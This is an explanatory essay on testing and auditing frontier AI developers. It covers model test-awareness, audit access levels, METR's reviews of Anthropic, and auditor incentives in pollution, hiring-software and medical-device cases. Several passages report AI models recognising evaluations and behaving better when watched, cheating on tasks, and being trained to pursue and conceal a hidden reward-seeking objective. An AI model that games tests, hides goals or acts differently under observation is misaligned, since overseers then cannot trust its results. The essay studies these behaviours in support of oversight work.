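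Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three American companies in the study did better than that company's older ones. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models' rate of test recognition had risen from almost zero to near American levels within a few months.

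Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it thinks it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a measurement in which these signs appeared in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted only the cases in which this belief appeared to influence a choice the model made. These made up 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

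The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they recognize that they are being tested, so evaluators cannot treat every result as a best case.

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it sometimes cheats. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and the author calls it very tentative.
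- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' choices in OpenAI's safety tests with similar choices in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a correct and an incorrect description moved the results in opposite directions. A model that guesses wrongly what the evaluator wants may therefore look less safe than it is.
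- In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 internally distinguished most tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

An evaluator who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't say how much to correct the result, or even in which direction. cheema criticises Anthropic on these grounds for publishing how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but very little about how its behaviour changed. Apollo Research was appropriately cautious about GPT-6 Astra. Given the high recognition rate and the short testing period, it did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

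Recognition also weakens the 3/*n* bound. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 trials but mentions being tested in 41.1% of them. If the evaluator discards those trials, about 1,770 remain and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.17%. Even that may be too low, because the model could have recognised some of the remaining tests without mentioning it.

Evaluators can try to make their tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulations of work inside an AI company that models could barely distinguish from real use, and found no sabotage of safety research. OpenAI instead took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had GPT-6 Astra redo the final part of each with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of the tasks, compared with 0.135% for the previous model. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness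 of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, against 0.76% in the original records. Outside evaluators can't use this method unless the developer shares its records. Any evaluator can follow Li and colleagues' suggestion to publish how often the model recognised the test next to the test result.

### Where testing works well

Testing is much more convincing for a narrow, exactly defined property, as long as nobody is trying to cause a failure. An example is the email firm's requirement that its sorting program put no more than 1% of urgent messages in the wrong queue. An outside evaluator can draw a random sample of last month's urgent messages, have two people decide where each one belongs, and run the program on them. Because the messages are real, the sample represents real use and contains little that would reveal a test. Customers reporting an urgent problem, such as an overheating battery, also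 have no reason to disguise it.

Suppose the program puts 24 of 3,000 messages in the wrong queue. That is 0.8%, the same rate the firm found in its own test. But the 95% range runs from about 0.5% to 1.2%, so the evaluator can't yet say that the program meets the firm's 1% limit. If the rate stays the same over 10,000 messages, the top of the range falls just below 1%. The evaluator can then state with good confidence that this version of the program meets the limit for the kind of mail the firm's client shops receive. If the shops start selling electric scooters, the mail will change and the evaluator will need a new sample.

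## Auditing a frontier developer: access, evidence and levels of assurance

By running the email firm's program on 10,000 real messages, the shops could learn most of what they need to know about that program, but very little about the company that trained the language model inside it. That developer probably uses newer models internally before anyone outside has heard of them. It keeps the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, on servers that a thief might reach. Someone there also decides whether a test result is bad enough to delay a launch.

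Brundage and colleagues propose audits that check all of this against the company's own policies, the law and good industry practice. Auditors would need deep access to information the company does not publish. An audit mainly supports one of the four claims behind "this AI is safe", namely that the developer's own safety statements are true. It can also show whether the company follows its stated processes.

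### What a test of the model leaves out

Suppose tests show that a model reliably refuses to help attack a power grid. Anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away, so the public's protection also depends on the company's passwords, locks and staff vetting, which tests of the model do not cover. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to draw conclusions about the whole company from one component, however well tested.

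Internal use raises a similar problem. A developer may let its staff use an unreleased model with fewer safeguards than customers get, on the same network that holds its code and its next model. Some models may never go on sale. A test scheduled for just before release comes too late to prevent any damage a model does inside the company before then.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, the non-profit evaluator METR examined the risk that AI agents deliberately cause harm inside an AI company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR asked what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. It also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public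 evidence METR published, but had no editorial control over the public report.

Safety decisions are harder to examine than models because much of the evidence is in meetings and emails. An auditor might ask who could have stopped the last launch, and whether that person saw the test results before the company announced the launch date. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a deadline. They compare this with the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which regulators let Boeing certify too much of its own work.

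Few outside assessments went this far when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They concentrated on what models could do and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception, and gave comparatively little attention to governance and safety culture. Confidential contracts usually set the terms of the assessments.

The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that the list covered every case involving frontier AI and serious harm. This only modestly supports the list, since a public database is unlikely to contain incidents that a company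 noticed and kept to itself.

### What each kind of access can answer

"Access" can mean anything from a customer account to a desk in the developer's office. Each kind answers different questions.

- The public interface shows how the product responds to customers. An evaluator can find failures this way, but often can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.
- Access to the model's written reasoning, or to a version without the outer filters, helps to explain a result. It can reveal that a model passed a test because it recognised the test.
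- With the weights, an evaluator can examine the model's internal activity and train the model further, for example to find out what it can do once the refusals are gone.
- Training data and training records can show whether the model saw the test questions in advance, and what behaviour the developer rewarded.
- Staff know how a procedure works on a busy day, and which objections never reached the minutes. But they may be loyal to their employer, or afraid of it.
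- Internal records, such as test logs, security logs and board papers, can show whether the company ran a test when it said it did, what the result was and who saw it.

Auditors can sometimes make do with a developer's answers to good questions. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it sent the company an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that its measurements of the model's capabilities were not misleading. The answers are useful if OpenAI knew them and gave them honestly, but METR would have needed more access to check either condition.

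An Anthropic experiment shows how much access can matter. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to have a bad objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this aim.

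The teams had three days to find the objective, without knowing what it was or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, analysing the model's internal activity and attacking the model with unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

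This is good evidence that such access can help, but four teams and one model are too few to measure how much. The teams also differed in their members and methods, so the fourth might have failed even with full access, or a luckier team might have succeeded without it. The task was easier than a real audit because the training data included documents that spelled out the biases. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data would contain no such documents. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a commercial model has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is.

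### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to tell readers how much evidence supports their conclusions, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | Access and work | Confidence in the result | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company supplies | Mainly supports conclusions about a particular system | Baseline for frontier AI in general |
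| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Supports broader conclusions about risks across the company | Near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | More direct checking, across the company's systems and processes | Leaves fewer assumptions for the reader to accept | Not yet feasible, so pilots first |
| AAL-4 | The most extensive checking | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible, with pilots to follow those for AAL-3 |

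Audits take longer and cost more at each level because the auditors verify more for themselves. For example, a developer might say that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and found no cause for concern. At the lowest level, auditors might read the full internal report and check that the public summary matches it, but this wouldn't reveal whether the company had made up the report. Auditors with more access could take the original logs from the company's servers or rerun the tests. The highest level isn't feasible yet because, to rule out deception altogether, auditors would also need to know that the company had no second set of logs and no other model running on undisclosed computers.

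Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of practice when they wrote, and count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They recommend research and pilots to make the higher levels possible, and think some future systems will need them. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, who might do such audits. They know the work well, and some of their employers would gain from more such audits.

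The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, gives outsiders a smaller role. Its August 2025 account treats outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal work. Outsiders can rerun a test, challenge the method or supply expertise that the company lacks. Relying mainly on internal work is sensible in that the developer knows its systems best and has to test them anyway. But if the developer chooses which questions need a second opinion, the question it would prefer to avoid may get no outside review. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, and to change the scope when they find something unexpected. The developer would have a chance to correct factual errors, but no control over the conclusions.

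### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available example of how an audit develops as access increases. In a pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's first review, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR knew what the public version left out. Brundage and colleagues count this review as AAL-1. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy, and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly.

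A review in May was less favourable. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the level of risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating it fully.

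METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field. On the evidence in the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. The finding that Anthropic had reached its conclusion on inadequate evidence was more useful than METR's agreement with that conclusion, because Anthropic might use the same method on a more dangerous model.

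In the next, much larger assessment, METR went beyond reviewing a document that Anthropic had written and investigated for itself how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. That comes to about 27 person-weeks, whereas METR had only ten business days to run its own tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

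METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied staff surveys, staffing figures, training compute (the amount of computation used to train models) and performance data for released and unreleased models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR published its conclusions on November 5. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

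That interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. It also said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The speed-up may not carry over to most real work, which is harder to score than well-specified tasks.

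METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. No outside test of a finished model could have produced such an estimate, because it depends on how the company works.

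By Brundage and colleagues' definitions, this assessment seems to go beyond AAL-1 in access. METR studied one question in depth, so the assessment was narrower than AAL-2, which involves a broad look at risks across the company.

### The August report, in public and in private

METR also used its access to check what Anthropic had already told the public. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with the private version that METR had. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor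 of 1.97.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But a reader would probably have concluded that the company was comfortably below two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor who checked only whether the sentence was true would have missed this problem, and finding it required seeing the private estimate and its range of uncertainty.

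In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger is certain, so this finding is serious even if the present risk is low.

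### What an outside reader can check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's November assessment, and used it extensively. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely.

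METR had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any findings depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is a considerable improvement on undisclosed omissions.

Readers can look up published benchmark scores for released models and try a similar calculation. They can also check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, and compare its account of the August report with Anthropic's public text. But they can't check the scores of unreleased models, the interviews, or whether another analyst would have interpreted the redacted evidence the same way. The redactions prevent outsiders from offering a second opinion, which would be especially valuable here because METR says much of that evidence had several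 plausible interpretations. Its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together.

Redactions don't always have this effect. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public report had left out: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. METR said that none of this material had affected the conclusions. That statement is much more useful than the number of redactions for judging how far to trust the audit, although readers have to take METR's word for it too.

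White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions in a December 4 letter to a British parliamentary committee, titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess, and declined to give the committee the unredacted report.

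A deeper disagreement concerns whether expert verdicts are enough. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It proposes letting evaluators see the information and report evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is roughly how financial auditing works, where few shareholders ever see a company's invoices.

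In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the science of AI risk is too immature for audits like those of company accounts. Cotra works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. Accountants have settled methods, but there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are often too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra therefore wants outsiders to investigate the main questions as scientists would, and to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy what works, outside scientists could disagree, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

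On present evidence, Cotra's argument seems stronger for questions like METR's, where experts with the same data can reasonably disagree. It is weaker for simple factual claims, such as that a company ran a certain test, because the public gains little from reading logs that an honest auditor has already checked. Cotra also accepts that confidentiality and limited staff time rule out full openness. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

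### Trade secrets and security

Deep access creates its own risks. An auditor might carry one developer's methods to a competitor, even without meaning to. An organisation that holds secrets from several developers is also an attractive target for hackers, and probably has a smaller security team than any of those developers.

METR's experience shows that the second risk is real. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

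To protect a developer's secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. For material too sensitive to show anyone, they suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise it for the auditors. This needs care, because the auditors couldn't check the AI system's output against the original. If the developer supplied the AI system, they would be relying on the company they were auditing.

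Anthropic has adopted the on-site approach. In October 2026 it began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

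Using the developer's laptops and offices reduces the chance that secrets leak through METR's own systems. It also gives the developer control over its auditors' equipment, and a team that spends months among the people it is assessing may find it harder to criticise them. Access alone doesn't make an audit good. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

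On-site work protects the evidence but does not help outsiders verify the result. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose two versions of the audit report: a summary or redacted version for the public, and a full version for the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would still have to rely on someone else's judgment, but a regulator with the full version could contradict an auditor who had been too generous.

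The parliamentary committee is now asking for something similar. Its chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Anthropic the same day the company refused. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argued that the risk of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the material, but does not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy of the unredacted report by December 11.

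## Who appoints, pays and supervises the auditor

METR did not charge Anthropic for its November assessment. Few organisations can afford to work for free, and in many audit markets the audited company chooses and pays the auditor and receives the report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists food safety, timber and carbon offsets among the fields that use this arrangement.

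Suppose the hypothetical security company asks three firms to audit its hacking agent. Two want to rerun the misuse tests, and the third offers to read the company's own results for half the price. If the company hires the third, the two careful firms lose a contract and have a reason to offer less thorough audits next time, even though nobody lied or took a bribe. An auditor who already has the job also wants to keep it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared the ratings of a credit agency paid by the companies it rates with those of an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

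One remedy is to have a regulator appoint the auditor, or to choose the auditor by lottery. Another is to pay the fee from a common pool. Governments can also license auditors and withdraw the licence, courts can make careless auditors pay damages, and the law can require companies to publish the audit report or change auditors every few years. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues add disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, and waiting periods before staff move between developers and auditors.

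### Random assignment in Gujarat

The best evidence on these remedies comes from audits of factory pollution in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant in a later experiment hired a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

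By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the system produced unreliable information. Among plants that reported a price, an audit cost about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time), well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples. Many auditors presumably weren't taking all the samples.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and made four changes there:

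- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

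The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of these plants. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading attracts little attention, but the colleges found only 19% in that range.

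Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings from the ordinary audits falsely showed compliance, compared with about 5% under the new arrangement. Some audit firms worked in both groups. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned them than when the plant had hired them. This suggests that the arrangement itself affected what firms reported, and that the experiment hadn't simply attracted more honest firms.

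About six months after the last audits, the plants with assigned auditors were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, gives the reduction as 28%. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

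The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. A higher fee achieves little if the plant can bribe the auditor and nobody remeasures. Remeasuring is less effective if plants can still choose an auditor known to be lenient, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work. The clearest evidence for a single change is for the accuracy bonus. When it began, the assigned auditors' readings rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, although this comparison was not randomised.

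Licensing and rotation look inadequate on their own, because Gujarat already had both when 29% of readings were false. A new auditor has little reason to be stricter than the last one if it depends on the same customers. In 2015 Gujarat adopted the experiment's approach across the state, using software that assigns auditors at random so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator also set the fee in advance.

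This approach would suit some AI audits. A second evaluator with the same version of the hacking agent could rerun a sample of the first evaluator's tests, much as the colleges remeasured waste water. The approach would work less well for METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which varied widely with the method. Two honest auditors could disagree, so a bonus for agreement would reward them for guessing each other's answers.

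### Publishing the audits of hiring software in New York

New York City lets employers or the vendors of hiring software commission an independent auditor of their choice, and it relies on public disclosure. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using software that scores or selects job applicants unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, information about the audit must be public and candidates must receive certain notices.

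The central calculation is the *impact ratio*. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to the next round, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages the group with the lower rate. Local Law 144 requires the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and continue using the software without breaking this law.

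For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits. They found 116, carried out by 11 auditors and published by early November 2024. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Suppose another 50 people of unknown sex had applied in the example above, and all of them were women. The women's ratio would be 0.53 if none of them advanced and 1.2 if all of them did, but the audit would publish 0.8 in both cases. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that it is extreme to assume all the applicants with missing data come from one group. When they assumed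 the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits were even less informative about the software. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little real data, and in at least one case a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. One auditor reported whether software had "passed", including in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed the software. The auditor may have been lenient, or companies with bad results may have stopped using the software and published nothing.

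Publishing audits can only discipline auditors if people can find and compare their work. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no public register in the city, and some employers replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. A more basic obstacle, described by Wright and colleagues in *Null Compliance* (2024), is that employers have wide discretion over whether their software falls under the law. When an audit is missing, an outsider therefore can't tell whether the company is ignoring the law or has no duty to comply.

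The city was in a better position to find out, but was not very effective at it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer and auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the figures. City officials found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The city received only two complaints in two years, perhaps because rejected applicants seldom know why software ranked them low.

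The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and might gain business from stricter enforcement. The department also now has more money and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department's commissioner, Sam Levine, to enforce the city's consumer and worker protection laws more aggressively.

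### Certified breast implants and the certifier's liability

A certifier that courts can order to pay damages for carelessness has a reason to resist customers who want an easy certificate. But the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, shows why this remedy is less dependable than it sounds.

European law required an outside assessment before PIP could sell its implants, so PIP hired the German certification body TÜV Rheinland, which assessed the company's quality system and design documents. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. Meanwhile, PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents, and staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, roughly 300,000 women or more worldwide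 had received PIP implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year because TÜV had had no such evidence.

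French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV had been negligent. In May 2021, more than a decade after inspectors discovered the fraud, the Paris Court of Appeal held that it had been.

The European ruling gives certifiers an incentive to check less, because their duty to investigate further begins when they have grounds for suspicion, and a certifier that checks very little will rarely have any. The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices. Certifiers must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and a lead auditor may not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

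An AI company could deceive an assessor much as PIP did, by supplying a model with stronger safeguards than the one it sells. The assessor can guard against this fairly cheaply by opening an ordinary customer account under another name and repeating some of the tests. This check can't be used on a model that the company uses only internally.

### The rules in the EU and Illinois

European and American legislators have written rules for AI assessments, and under nearly all of these rules the company either chooses its assessor or uses none.

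| Rule | Who chooses the assessor | Criteria | Who sees the result | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | Nobody, since the provider assesses itself | The Act's requirements, including risk management, data quality and human oversight | Authorities can demand the technical file, and the public usually sees a register entry | December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, outside assessment | Usually the provider, from government-approved bodies | The same requirements, plus product law where it applies | The provider gets the assessment, and authorities can obtain the documents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
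| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The developer | Risk limits in the developer's own safety framework | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The law's duties, including compliance with the developer's own framework | The public and state officials, with redactions | January 2028 |

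The EU AI Act lists hiring software as high-risk, along with systems for credit scoring and school admissions. The Act's requirements for hiring software are much fuller than New York's, but providers of these high-risk systems assess their own compliance and sign a declaration. New York requires an outsider to calculate a few numbers for hiring software but sets no limits for them.

The rules differ for biometric systems such as face recognition. A provider that fully applies the relevant European standards may assess its own system. Otherwise it needs a *notified body*, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved and notified to the European Commission. AI in a product such as a medical device also goes to a notified body if the law on that product requires one. Providers can usually choose any suitable notified body, but a public authority acts as the notified body for biometric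 systems intended for the police or immigration services.

The Act makes it harder for providers to shop around for a lenient notified body. A provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies tell each other about certificates they have refused or withdrawn. Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance. They assess the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, and can ask for further tests or run their own. They may test the AI system again during later audits but are not required to.

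The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments agreed that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late.

The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for severe, large-scale risks, in addition to the company's own tests. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also proceed without one if it has searched for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none, though it must then allow for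 the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception seems reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it leaves developers with little reason to help increase their number.

The developer sends the evaluators' reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can therefore compare the developer's conclusions with the evaluators', although the developer chose the evaluators and set the level of risk it would accept.

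Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 1, 2028, these companies must retain an independent auditor every year.

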